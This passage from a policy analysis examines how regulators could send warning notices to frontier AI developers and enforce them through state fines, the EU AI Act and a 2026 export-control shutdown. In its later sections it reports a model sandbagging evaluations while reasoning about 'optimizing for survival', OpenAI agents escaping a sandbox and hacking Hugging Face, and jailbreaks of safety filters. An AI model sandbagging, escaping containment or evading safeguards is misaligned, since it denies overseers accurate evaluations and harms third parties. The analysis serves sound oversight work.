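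A prior approval requirement seems neither necessary nor sufficient for warning letters to work. Tesla and most of the companies that the CPSC approached agreed to recalls without such a requirement, and many e-cigarette retailers ignored their letters even though their products needed approval. Recall power alone doesn't explain the pattern either, because the regulators in all four industries have some form of it. The firm's response seems to depend more on whether it expects the regulator to use its powers soon. Tesla's letter described the next steps, while a supplement maker could see that the FDA hardly ever ordered recalls.

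Four cases can't prove this because they differ in too many ways. Carmakers face a credible recall process, but they are also few, large and easy to find, and any of these could explain why Tesla gave in. The results aren't comparable either. A retailer that quietly removes a product counts as a success in the e-cigarette study, but a supplement maker that did the same would not count as having recalled anything. Regulators also choose whom to write to, so one agency's letters may go to more stubborn firms than another's.

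Comparisons within an industry, such as USPlabs before and after the detention, are more convincing. A better test would follow many firms across a change in the law. For example, researchers could compare how firms responded to warning letters before and after the FDA gained the power to order recalls of food and cosmetics.

### How frontier developers differ from small sellers

Small online sellers can be hard to identify. In May 2022, the FDA sent a supplement warning letter to the wrong company because a website misstated its owner (FDA, 2022). A regulator is unlikely to make that mistake with five to ten frontier developers. Pellam, like Tesla and unlike a vape shop, also can't close its website and reopen under another name over a weekend, because it would still need its data centres, staff and large customers.

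The comparison is less encouraging on penalties. A single maximum fine is about 2 percent of annual revenue for a vape shop with $1 million in sales, while California's maximum fine for a first violation is about 0.2 percent of Pellam's revenue. If many small sellers ignored their letters despite facing larger fines relative to their revenue, Pellam's size won't make it comply unless the regulator can impose a more serious consequence.

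Inspection could be harder too. Cohen's team bought supplements online and analysed their contents, but buying a subscription to Pellam's model would not show how long the company had tested it. The regulator would need company records, as NHTSA did.

If Pellam released its model's weights, many people with copies would be as hard to trace as the maker of the heated insoles. The CPSC deals with hard-to-reach sellers partly by sending takedown notices for online listings, and it had issued 100,000 by May 2026, according to Buchalter's *Product Liability Insider* (2026). A regulator could send similar notices to websites that host model weights. These would make new copies harder to find but, as with LLaMA, wouldn't retrieve existing ones.

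## What regulators can do to a frontier AI developer that ignores a notice

A vape shop can look up how rarely the FDA follows a warning letter with a penalty. Pellam has almost no enforcement record to consult, so it would have to judge a notice by what the law lets the sender do next. In California, New York and Illinois, the sender's main option is to sue for a fine. The European Commission can ask a company to withdraw a model from the market and fine it if it refuses. In June 2026, the US Commerce Department used an export law to get Anthropic to switch off its two newest models within hours.

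### Fines under the state laws

California's SB 53 doesn't mention warning notices, but the attorney general doesn't need a statute to send one. The state's Office of Emergency Services, which collects developers' reports of safety incidents, could also send one. Pellam would have more reason to worry about a notice from the attorney general, because only the attorney general can sue for the penalty.

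The $1 million maximum applies to each violation, and Pellam may have committed more than one. The text in AGORA's archive requires a large developer to publish a transparency report by the time it releases a new model. The developer must summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk and how much outside evaluators took part. An honest report from Pellam would have shown that no outside evaluators took part, giving the regulator a reason to ask questions even if the former employee had said nothing. Omitting this or claiming otherwise would be a second violation.

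The law also has no rule for counting a breach that continues. If each day of sales without the tests counted separately, two months would expose Pellam to about $60 million. But a court could just as well treat the early release as a single breach.

SB 53 gives no one the power to suspend or recall a model, but it leaves existing remedies in place. California's Unfair Competition Law lets the attorney general ask a judge to stop an unlawful business practice, so an injunction against Pellam is conceivable. Pellam would reply that the legislature chose fines for this violation and that the early release is already over, and a judge might well agree.

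New York's RAISE Act will work in much the same way from January 2027, except that its new office has some powers of its own. The office can impose the $1,000-a-day penalty for a missing or false disclosure statement only "after notice and hearing", so the law requires notice here. The New York State Senate text attaches only financial sanctions to the ban on operating without a current statement, so the ban doesn't appear to let the office stop a model. The office can also write rules (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026), and might use them to set up a regular procedure for notices and replies, but presumably couldn't use them to give itself a recall power. An older New York law lets the attorney general ask a court to stop repeated or persistent illegality, but one early release would probably not qualify.

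Neither state gives Pellam a right to cure, so it could finish its tests promptly after a letter and still be sued. In practice, an attorney general who wanted the tests done would probably offer to drop the matter if Pellam completed them.

Illinois's Senate Bill 315 also takes effect in January 2027. *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, a summary by the law firm Latham & Watkins, gives the same maximum fines as New York's and lists the attorney general as the only enforcer. Illinois adds a requirement that large developers arrange an annual compliance audit by an independent third party from 2028. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* describes Illinois as the first state to require such audits. An auditor might discover Pellam's six days without a whistleblower's help, though possibly many months after the release.

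### The European Commission's power to request a recall

A company can put a general-purpose model on the EU market without the European Commission's permission. Once the model is there, the Commission may request under the current text of *Article 93* of the AI Act that the company "restrict the making available on the market, withdraw or recall the model".

Under Article 101 of the AI Act, the European Commission can fine a company that doesn't comply with its request to recall a model. The maximum fine is 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission has been able to enforce these requests since August 2026, so they are effectively compliance orders. The FDA also requests recalls, but it can't fine a drug maker just for declining. The Commission can therefore act to remove a model from the market without controlling which models enter it, a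 power no US state gives its regulators.

The Commission would probably act in stages. It can first request documents, and the European Commission's *Article 91* requires it to state the legal basis, the purpose and a deadline. JD Supra's *The EU AI Act* notes that companies face fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. So the Commission could find out how long Pellam had tested its model, much as NHTSA got repair data from Tesla. It can also evaluate the model under Article 92. Before the Commission requests any measure, its AI Office may open a "structured dialogue" with the company, which would be a natural point to issue a warning notice.

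During the dialogue, a company whose model poses a systemic risk (roughly, a risk to the EU as a whole) can offer commitments to reduce it. The Commission can then make those commitments legally binding and close the case before the company has carried them out, whereas the FDA does not issue a close-out letter on a promise alone.

Article 93 doesn't clearly cover Pellam's violation. The Commission's power to request compliance measures refers only to Articles 53 and 54, which deal mainly with documentation, copyright and legal representatives, while the duty to test the most capable models is in Article 55. The Commission can request safety measures for risks from those models only if its own evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern", so it would first have to run something like the tests Pellam skipped. The only condition for requesting a withdrawal or recall is that it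 be "necessary and appropriate", but Pellam would surely argue that three missing weeks of tests don't make a withdrawal necessary.

### When ignoring a notice is cheaper

Pellam's choice still depends on whether the correction costs less than the expected penalty plus other losses. With sales of $500 million a year, or about $57,000 an hour, the company would take in enough to cover California's maximum fine in about 17.5 hours. A developer with sales of $20 billion a year would do so in about 26 minutes.

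The table compares several penalties with the $3.8 million Pellam would lose by suspending the new model for four weeks. It ignores other losses for now. The daily penalty is the $26,315 that NHTSA threatened in the brake light case, charged every day for a year.

| Penalty | Total for Pellam | Probability above which complying is cheaper |
|---|---|---|
| California's maximum for one violation | $1 million | None, even a certain fine is too small |
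| First-violation maximums in California, New York and Illinois combined | $3 million | None |
| $26,315 a day for a year | $9.6 million | 40 percent |
| EU fine of 3 percent of turnover | $15 million | 26 percent |

The EU figure is slightly too low for a company of Pellam's size, because the alternative maximum of €15 million is worth more than $15 million at recent exchange rates.

The daily penalty would exceed the cost of the suspension after 146 days. A daily penalty grows while the company stalls, whereas a fixed fine is worth less to the regulator the longer the case takes. But at a rate as low as the $1,000 a day that New York charges for registration failures, Pellam could hold out for more than ten years.

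A fine based on turnover grows with the company. If Pellam were twice the size, it would lose twice as much from the suspension and face twice the fine, so the 26 percent would stay the same. But if a single model brings in more than about 39 percent of a company's sales, four weeks without it costs more than 3 percent of annual turnover, and the company could rationally pay the maximum fine rather than suspend the model. That assumes a worldwide suspension. If the Commission asked Pellam to withdraw the model only from the EU market, Pellam would lose only the model's EU sales, while the fine would still depend on the company's worldwide sales.

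The state fines are much more likely to secure compliance when the correction is cheap. Suppose the attorney general asks Pellam to finish the tests while the model stays on sale, and this costs $300,000. Even a 30 percent chance of a $1 million fine is then enough to match that cost. An attorney general without a stop order could probably get a developer to hand over missing documents, file late reports and run overdue tests, but not to suspend its best model.

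### Recalling hosted, released and internal models

The AI Act distinguishes withdrawal, which stops further supply, from recall, which takes back or disables what customers already have. It defines both terms for AI systems but not for the underlying models.

For a hosted model, the difference between stopping new access and withdrawing existing access hardly matters, because the developer controls every copy and can end both together. It may have to involve cloud providers such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which also sell access to some developers' models. The developer can reduce the disruption by sending customers' requests to an older model. It can also restore the original within a day, so a mistaken recall does less lasting harm than destroying physical goods such as fireworks. Customers who have built products on the model may still lose a lot of business in the meantime.

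A developer can stop distributing model weights it has released, but it mostly can't recall the copies others have downloaded, as Meta found with LLaMA. Pellam could only take down its download page and stop issuing updates. A warning notice is therefore much more useful before the weights are published, and the regulator has to learn of the planned release in time to issue one.

Recalling a model that only the developer's own staff use would mean ending their access, stopping any automated work that runs on the model and perhaps blocking access to the weights. Deleting the weights would be more thorough, but it could destroy evidence, and the developer could train a similar model again. A recall would set back the company's research, and that loss is harder to estimate than a month of lost sales.

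The law also gives regulators less power over models that a developer uses only internally. The power in Article 93 to restrict or withdraw a model applies to models on the market, and SB 53 defines deployment as giving a model to third parties. SB 53 does require a large developer's framework to cover internal use, and the developer must normally send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks from that use every three months. California might therefore learn about a dangerous internal model before its release. But the office couldn't order the company to stop using the model, and outsiders would struggle to check that the company had stopped.

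### The Claude Fable 5 shutdown

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on Tuesday, 9 June 2026. Both use the same underlying model, which is very good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Fable was for the general public and had strong safeguards against that use. Mythos had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of partners defending their own systems. A source close to the company told Axios that Anthropic had notified the government of the release several times and that officials had not objected.

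That Thursday, Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, told officials that its researchers had found a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reported that at least five other companies also called the administration. On Friday morning, officials spent hours trying to get Anthropic to pull the model. An Anthropic source said the government then called at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take down both models because of a "national security threat", without further details, but the models stayed up.

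At 5:21 p.m. Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, threatening criminal and civil penalties. News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a reprint of a Bloomberg story, quotes its central demand that Anthropic, "until further notice", apply for a licence before exporting either model to any country or giving access to any "foreign person" anywhere. This covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched the models off for everyone, and Fable was offline by about 10 p.m.

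Anthropic complied but objected the same evening. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company wrote that a narrow jailbreak should not be "cause for recalling a commercial model deployed to hundreds of millions of people". Before the launch, it had spent weeks, and thousands of hours in total, testing the safeguards with the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute and others. It also complained that officials had given it only verbal evidence of the jailbreak.

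Anthropic staff met Commerce officials on 15 June, and talks continued for two weeks. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that Amazon's researchers had prompted Fable into identifying software vulnerabilities and, in one case, writing code that showed how to exploit one. Anthropic says that when it tried the same tasks on other models, several weaker ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tested could write the exploit code.

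Anthropic trained a new classifier anyway, a smaller AI system that screens requests, and reported that it blocked the Amazon technique more than 99 percent of the time. The classifier also flagged harmless coding requests more often, and Anthropic sent those to an older model. The company promised the government early access to its most capable future models, quick reports of serious jailbreaks, and staff and computing power for joint research.

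On 26 June, Lutnick allowed a list of approved organisations to use Mythos again. In a letter quoted in Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*, he wrote that "appropriate safeguards are in place" for these trusted partners. Four days later, he withdrew the controls on both models. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* quotes his explanation that the department had worked with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5", but adds that it was unclear which changes or assurances had persuaded officials. Anthropic restored access on 1 July, nineteen days after the shutdown.

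The two sides disagree about what happened before the letter. David Sacks, formerly the White House's lead adviser on AI, said the government had asked Anthropic to fix the vulnerability or pull the model, and that Anthropic refused (Rozenshtein, 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*). A source close to the company told Fox Business that officials gave no details and that Anthropic never refused to fix anything (*Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). Katie Moussouris, a security executive who was shown the Amazon report by Anthropic, thought the government's response went far beyond what the researchers had found. Anthropic chose to consult her, but her view is consistent with the company's tests on other models.

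Either way, an informal request failed and a binding order worked the same day. The request was a poor example of a warning notice, so its failure is weaker evidence against such notices than it looks. A notice modeled on the FDA's would have described the jailbreak and asked for a reply and a plan within fifteen working days. Anthropic had a new classifier ready in under three weeks, so a proper notice might have produced the same fix while hundreds of millions of people kept using Fable. But if officials were right about the danger, attackers could also have used Fable during those weeks.

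### Removal through an export licence

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter because he had no recall statute. The Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls for the Commerce Department, can use these letters to tell a single company privately that it now needs a licence. The bureau had already used them to block sales of advanced chips to China. According to Rozenshtein, Lutnick's letter was the first use of export controls to restrict access to an AI model.

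The episode shows that the government can remove a hosted model without a recall law, but not quite that it can do so without licensing, because the letter created a licence requirement for two of one company's models after their release. A person familiar with the events told Axios that the result was "a de-facto licensing regime". An administration official said that any model at the level of Mythos or above would have to go through the administration.

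The legal basis for restricting foreign nationals' access to Fable is doubtful, as Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains. Under the export rules, releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country. But someone who types a question into Fable gets an answer, not the weights or the source code. The bureau has treated cloud computing as a service outside its rules, and wrote in 2016 that potential access to technology is not by itself a release. Lutnick also cited a rule about military intelligence users connected with certain countries, such as Russia and China, but he restricted access for every foreign national.

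The government's best answer may be that rivals can extract much of a model's ability by asking it enormous numbers of questions and training their own model on the replies. The *Harvard Law Review* essay argues that this is unconvincing, since the rules don't treat releasing finished software as releasing its source code, even though engineers can sometimes recover the code from the software. Rozenshtein is more sympathetic and considers the legal framework at least plausible on its face. He suggests that particular answers, such as help with a cyberattack, might count as controlled technology, which would support blocking those answers more easily than blocking the model. He also points out that in January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which would have been largely unnecessary if the controls already covered such access.

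Legion Legaltech sued over the order on 23 June, but Anthropic complied and negotiated. Under the Export Control Reform Act, individuals who wilfully break the rules risk up to twenty years in prison, so Anthropic had good reason to obey even if it thought it would probably win in court. A few weeks earlier, it had also filed confidentially to go public, which made a long fight with the government even less attractive.

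This power would be a poor substitute for an ordinary enforcement step. It depends on foreign access and national security, so officials might stretch it to cover Pellam's skipped bioweapons test but could hardly use it for a late incident report. It was also imprecise, because a measure against foreign users took the model away from Americans too. Rozenshtein warned that restricting foreign employees could keep out some of the researchers needed to fix the problem. The power would probably fail for released weights, since the export rules exempt software already widely available to the public.

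Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the bureau, defended the letter at a congressional hearing in July. He said the department had acted on its own evaluation of the risks and not on a phone call (S&P Global, 2026). He also said other departments had not reviewed the decision and did not need to. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the committee, objected that the government was making major policy through private letters to individual companies instead of rules that apply to everyone.

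On 2 June, ten days before the letter, President Trump signed an executive order telling agencies to set up a voluntary framework under which developers could give the government access to a model up to 30 days before release. But Kessler told the committee that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they don't take part. Since June, the Commerce Department has therefore been able to back an informal request with a serious threat of export controls, at least for hosted models with dangerous cyber abilities. California's attorney general can't back a letter with the same threat, because the state can't issue export controls.

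### The bills before Congress

In its June statement, Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, as long as a statute set out a fair and transparent process for doing so. Congress has not passed such a statute. *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026), by the AI policy publication Transformer, compares three proposals. Under each, a new regulator in the Commerce Department could have models evaluated, and the government could block dangerous ones. All three would leave stronger state laws in force.

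Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would create licensing by requiring developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. As with the Ada Lovelace Institute's proposal, a notice would have real force but should seldom be needed for an untested model. Most notices would concern what happened after approval.

Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act comes closest to supplying the missing step without licensing. Its revised version would let the government block a dangerous model but would not set binding federal safety standards. In Pellam's case, the regulator could threaten to block the model, which would make a warning notice much harder to ignore. But it would have no federal testing standard to cite in the notice, and it would lack the evidence of danger it would need instead.

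The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies to gather evidence. They could have seen in the first week that Pellam's outside testers had not arrived. The draft would also make developers liable when their models' unintended actions harm third parties, so a company that ignored a warning might face larger claims later. Transformer doesn't describe a general approval requirement, but the government could require limits on how fast a developer's models improve. A company that needed permission to exceed such a limit would be close to needing a licence. Most of the measures would take eighteen months to start, which is slow for this industry. Fable had been on sale for only three days when the government intervened.

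Anthropic has circulated its own draft bill, which Politico published in October 2026. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, published by The Next Web that month, describes the draft. The government could block a model only by proving to a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. This would allow an injunction under a demanding standard, without licensing. It would protect developers from another letter like Lutnick's, and a judge would have to hear both sides' evidence. The leaked version would also override some state laws, which could have weakened the state fines, but Anthropic has promised to rewrite that wording.

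None of these descriptions includes a power to suspend a model solely because its developer skipped a test, even temporarily until the results come in. Under Anthropic's draft, the regulator would have to show that the model poses an imminent risk of catastrophe, even though nobody has properly tested it.

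## What a warning notice to an AI developer would contain

A notice to Pellam would be easy to write, because the company promised four weeks of outside tests and ran six days of in-house tests. Real disputes are often about what a promise means. In February 2026, a watchdog accused OpenAI of releasing a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, without safeguards that OpenAI's own rules required. OpenAI replied that the watchdog had misread the rules.

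### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sorts dangerous abilities into two levels, High and Critical, and lists the safeguards for each. A model is High in cybersecurity if it removes bottlenecks to large-scale hacking, for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. For "large-scale internal deployment" of such a model, OpenAI must have safeguards against misalignment, in which the model works against its developer's intentions.

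GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model that OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity. The Midas Project, a nonprofit that tracks AI companies' safety promises, alleged that OpenAI had not put the misalignment safeguards in place and had therefore broken SB 53. Nolan (2026) reported the allegation on 10 February, five days after the model's release, in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*.

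OpenAI had already addressed the point in the safety report published with the model, the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), where it wrote that it had "recently realized" that the framework's wording was ambiguous. It said it had meant to require the safeguards only when a model also had long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction. The company told Nolan that GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown this ability and that it was confident it had complied with SB 53. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, wrote that the documents didn't look ambiguous to him.

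Both sides can find support in the framework. The requirement doesn't mention autonomy, but the description of the risk beside it includes a passage that begins "In conjunction with a Long-range Autonomy capability". *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an analysis posted on the forum LessWrong before the dispute, concluded that a High rating in cybersecurity "probably" triggered the safeguards and criticized the text as unclear. OpenAI's reading isn't absurd, but the critics' reading seems better, since a description of a risk doesn't normally limit the requirement next to it.

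OpenAI's evidence about autonomy was weaker than its argument about the wording. It admitted in the system card that it had no robust test for long-range autonomy and relied on substitutes. It treated the model's hacking ability as High because it couldn't rule that out, but treated long-range autonomy as absent because it had no evidence of it. The same card mentions "improved long-horizon autonomy" and reports that US government testers saw the model make new findings after tens of hours of analysis. However, the model solved none of the multi-stage hacking scenarios that the security firm Irregular gave it.

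The attorney general's office told Nolan that it couldn't confirm or deny any investigation, and no regulator seems to have ruled publicly on GPT-5.3-Codex since. In July, newer OpenAI models escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, said these models clearly had long-range autonomy and asked where the safeguards were now (Nolan, 2026, *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has...*). But the newer models' behavior doesn't show that GPT-5.3-Codex had such autonomy five months earlier.

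California opened a formal investigation of the hack in August and served a subpoena on 29 September, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). It announced a lawsuit on 16 November. The department's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI failed to follow its own internal policies, but the title page cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, not SB 53. The court may well decide the case without settling what the disputed sentence required.

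### A notice to OpenAI

Suppose the attorney general had written to OpenAI on 2 March 2026, before anyone had heard of the Hugging Face attack.

The notice would cite SB 53's rule that a large developer must comply with its published safety framework. The attorney general would have to ask OpenAI which document was its SB 53 framework on 5 February. Nolan described the Preparedness Framework as legally binding in February and as voluntary in July, and in May OpenAI had published a separate document for SB 53, the *Frontier Governance Framework*. If OpenAI named a document other than the Preparedness Framework, the alleged violation might disappear, but OpenAI would have to show that it had published that document. Anthropic also has two documents. Gallagher's article on the Midas Project's findings, *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, describes Anthropic's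 compliance framework as much thinner than its voluntary policy.

Most of the evidence would come from OpenAI's own publications. The attorney general would quote the requirement, the High rating and OpenAI's damaging admission that it monitored its staff's use of the model only after the fact, which it wrote would not be adequate for a formal report on safeguards against internal risks. The notice should also include the evidence in OpenAI's favour, such as Irregular's results, and list what the state doesn't know, such as whether OpenAI had safeguards that it didn't describe in public.

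An invitation to rebut is more useful when it contains specific questions. The attorney general could ask:

- which tests OpenAI used to judge long-range autonomy, and what results would have changed its mind
- how long its staff had let the model work unattended
- when anyone at the company first wrote down that the safeguards depended on autonomy.

The last answer could largely settle the dispute. A 2025 memo setting out OpenAI's reading would suggest an honest drafting mistake, while a reading that first appeared days before the launch would look more like an excuse.

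For the correction, the attorney general could let OpenAI either put the safeguards in place or produce good evidence that the model lacked the autonomy. OpenAI should also fix the wording, as it had already promised to do. But new wording shouldn't be enough on its own, because it only changes what OpenAI must do from then on. If it were enough, a developer could cure any violation by deleting the promise it had broken.

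The reply would be due on 23 March, fifteen working days after 2 March. The notice would warn that the state could issue a subpoena or sue for SB 53's penalties. It would also say that the state would consider OpenAI's reply before deciding whether there had been a violation, which would give the company a fair chance to answer and help keep the notice non-final.

The FDA decides whether to close out a warning letter after it has verified the corrections. An AI regulator could state the test for closing a notice in the notice itself, so that both sides know it from the start. For OpenAI, the test might be that the safeguards had worked for thirty days, or that an outside evaluator agreed that the model lacked long-range autonomy. OpenAI should also have to show that the same is true of the model's successor. Otherwise, the regulator could spend months verifying a correction to a model that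 hardly anyone still used.

### Deadlines for different violations

AI developers can usually correct a problem faster than a drug factory can, and some of their violations can do harm much sooner. A notice should therefore set a deadline for the correction as well as for the reply. No existing law sets the deadlines proposed in the table.

| Violation | First response | Correction |
|---|---|---|
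| A required document is missing | 5 working days | 5 working days, or 15 if the developer never did the underlying assessment |
| An incident report is overdue | 2 working days, or 24 hours if lives are at risk | The same |
| A running model lacks a safeguard | 2 working days, with a temporary measure in place | 15 working days |
| The developer is about to do something irreversible | 24 hours, and always before the act | Postpone the act |
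| The developer has already done it | 24 hours, to confirm that it is keeping records | None, only limits on further damage |

A second Midas Project allegation concerns missing documents. OpenAI promised in its *Frontier Governance Framework* to give each new model a risk tier in four categories, including loss of control. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*, reported in September that OpenAI had given no tiers to the GPT-5.6 preview, GPT-5.6 or GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI again said it was confident that it complied. It had rated the models under the Preparedness Framework, which has no category for loss of control. If OpenAI had already worked out the tiers, it could publish them in an afternoon, and a deadline of five working days would leave its lawyers time to check for secrets. If it had never assessed loss of control, it would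 be missing safety work as well as a document, and the longer deadline would make sense.

The FDA's response period of fifteen working days, or about 21 days, is too long for a notice about a late incident report. Under the text of SB 53 in AGORA's archive, a developer must report a critical safety incident within fifteen days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The developer would therefore get longer to answer a letter about a late report than it had to write the report. A deadline also can't create a duty that the statute left out. SB 53 didn't require OpenAI to report the Hugging Face attack, as KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* explains. The law counts a loss of control as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury, although an incident can also qualify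 in other ways.

When a safeguard is missing, the notice should set one deadline for a temporary measure and another for the permanent safeguard. The attack on Hugging Face lasted roughly two and a half days, according to the California Department of Justice, so a model without adequate safeguards could carry out eight such attacks in a row in the 21 days before a reply was due. Two working days should be enough for a temporary measure, such as requiring a person to approve risky actions or cutting off the model's internet access. Fifteen working days for the permanent safeguard is demanding but possible. Anthropic trained its new classifier for Fable in under three weeks, although its best model was offline and it had strong reason to hurry.

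A much longer period might not end until the developer had released a newer model. OpenAI released the GPT-5.6 preview in June, GPT-5.6 in July and GPT-6 Astra in September. A sixty-day deadline starting at GPT-5.6's release would have covered most or all of its time as OpenAI's newest model.

A developer can't undo a release of weights, so the regulator has to send the notice before the release. The regulator can then ask the developer to postpone, and can go to court if the developer doesn't answer within a day. After a release, warning users about a known weakness could limit the damage but wouldn't correct the violation. Pellam's failure to run the tests is also partly irreversible. Late tests could still find a danger and protect future customers, but early customers would already have used an untested model.

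### The sixty-day cure period in Texas

The Texas Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Protection* (2025), in force since January 2026, gives firms a right to cure violations before the state can sue. The attorney general must send a firm written notice that names the provisions it has violated, and the state can't sue until the sixtieth day after the notice. It can't sue at all if, in that time, the firm cures the violation, sends a written statement with supporting documents, and changes its internal policies as far as needed to prevent further violations. The right to cure has no expiry date, according to *Texas Legislature Passes Comprehensive AI Bill*, a summary by the law firm Shook, Hardy & Bacon.

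Texas couldn't use this law against OpenAI over missing safeguards or against Pellam over skipped tests, because the law covers other conduct, such as designing AI to encourage suicide or crime or to discriminate unlawfully. But other legislatures might copy its procedure in laws that cover frontier developers.

The Texas procedure gives the firm more certainty than a discretionary notice does. A developer that knows it can't be sued if it corrects the problem has less reason to hide details from the regulator. With a discretionary notice, OpenAI's lawyers would probably worry that a frank reply could become evidence against the company, and might send a vague one.

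The sixty-day cure period in Texas delays enforcement. The attorney general can't bring any action during that time, and that seems to include a suit for an injunction. The wait applies even if the firm has no way of curing the violation. Such a notice would be close to useless against a developer about to publish dangerous weights. The notice must also state that the attorney general has determined that there is a violation. A regulator that hasn't yet heard the firm's side would find that hard to write honestly, and a court would have less reason to treat the notice as tentative.

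### Does a cure period make the first violation free?

A firm has little reason to comply beforehand if it has a right to cure, which lets it break a rule, wait for a notice and then comply without penalty. Suppose the tests Pellam promised cost $300,000 and there is a 30 percent chance that the regulator finds out if Pellam skips them. With a right to cure, Pellam pays for the tests only if it gets a notice, so skipping them costs $90,000 on average. Without that right, Pellam, if caught, pays for the tests and a fine of perhaps $1 million, so skipping them costs $390,000 on average. The right to cure therefore makes skipping the tests cheaper than running them, even before counting the sales Pellam gains by launching early.

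The objection is therefore largely correct for violations that firms commit knowingly. Texas reduces the problem by treating some violations as uncurable, with penalties of $80,000 to $200,000 each. Failing to cure a curable violation, or breaking the written statement about the cure, costs only $10,000 to $12,000. A continuing violation can cost up to $40,000 a day. Most of these sums are tiny for a frontier developer, though they might worry a small company.

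The objection is much weaker when the rule is unclear. A firm that honestly misread its duty didn't choose to break it, so the prospect of a fine wouldn't have deterred it. If OpenAI's account is true, a quick correction helps the public more than a penalty. But every firm will say it misread the rule, and because developers write their own frameworks, a generous right to cure would reward them for writing vaguely.

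A sensible compromise would give developers a right to cure only for missing documents, and only once for each requirement. For missing safeguards and skipped tests, the regulator would keep its discretion over penalties. But if it forgives every firm that replies on time, firms will learn that first violations go unpunished, just as they would under a right to cure. The regulator could avoid this by sometimes seeking a penalty despite a prompt correction, especially when the company's own records show that it knew what it was doing.

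### Verifying a correction without inspectors

The FDA can usually send someone to look at a factory. An AI regulator would have to combine several weaker methods.

Documents are the easiest evidence to use. Test logs, approval memos and records of a model's settings can show what a developer did and when. SB 53 lets developers redact the documents they publish but requires them to keep the full versions for five years, so the originals should exist, but they are harder to obtain. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) quotes the state's complaint that OpenAI answered subpoenas with "just a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and redacted messages. This is the state's account, and the state did learn from OpenAI that the company had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Still, a developer willing to resist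 a subpoena could also resist an advisory letter.

Outside auditors could see more, since a developer can show them secrets under a confidentiality agreement. Gallagher warns that an audit is worth little if the standard has little substance, and suspects that Anthropic would pass an audit against its compliance framework because the framework requires so little. An audit after a notice could avoid some of this problem by checking something specific, such as whether a particular safeguard was running on a given date. The developer would pay for the audit, but the regulator should approve the auditor.

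Government testers can check some safeguards directly. The UK's AI Security Institute tested GPT-5.3-Codex with OpenAI's filter for dangerous cyber requests switched on. OpenAI reported that the institute's staff found a jailbreak in about ten hours that needed only one message. The jailbreak worked on about 78 percent of a set of forbidden requests, with up to 200 attempts at each. OpenAI's own testers had already found six jailbreaks that worked on every example they tried, and the company released the model anyway, partly because it had other layers of protection. A regulator that insisted on a perfect filter would never close a notice, so it should agree on an acceptable failure rate at the start. Such tests also wouldn't have settled the February dispute, which was about how OpenAI used the model internally.

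Employees may be the best source on internal use. SB 53 has a channel for their reports, and someone on the safety team would know whether a promised monitor was running. But a regulator can't rely on a whistleblower coming forward. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment on how to implement SB 53, concludes that California needs to strengthen its ability to evaluate frontier models.

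Another problem with testing is that models increasingly recognise when someone is testing them. Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI systems, examined GPT-5.3-Codex before its release and found that the model sometimes deliberately did badly on questions about its abilities. In some cases the model's written reasoning referred to "optimizing for survival" by avoiding restrictions on its deployment. This weakens a developer's defence that its model lacks a dangerous ability, since a low score may show only that the model held back. OpenAI's framework allows for this by assuming a cautious upper limit on the model's ability, and a regulator could require the same. The regulator could also ask for records of ordinary work. If employees routinely left GPT-5.3-Codex running alone for days, that would be better evidence of autonomy than most tests.

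A developer could also install a safeguard, get its close-out letter and remove the safeguard a month later. Testing the public product won't necessarily reveal this. The California Department of Justice alleges that OpenAI puts safeguards on its public models but deliberately leaves them off while training and experimenting. The close-out letter should therefore be conditional on the developer promising to tell the regulator before it removes or weakens the safeguard. The developer should also record its settings in a log that staff can't alter afterwards. Government testers could return after thirty and ninety days, using ordinary customer accounts so that neither the company nor the model could easily tell them apart from other users. These measures would miss some changes inside the company, but a developer that lied about one would also risk breaking SB 53's ban on false statements.

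### Publishing the notice

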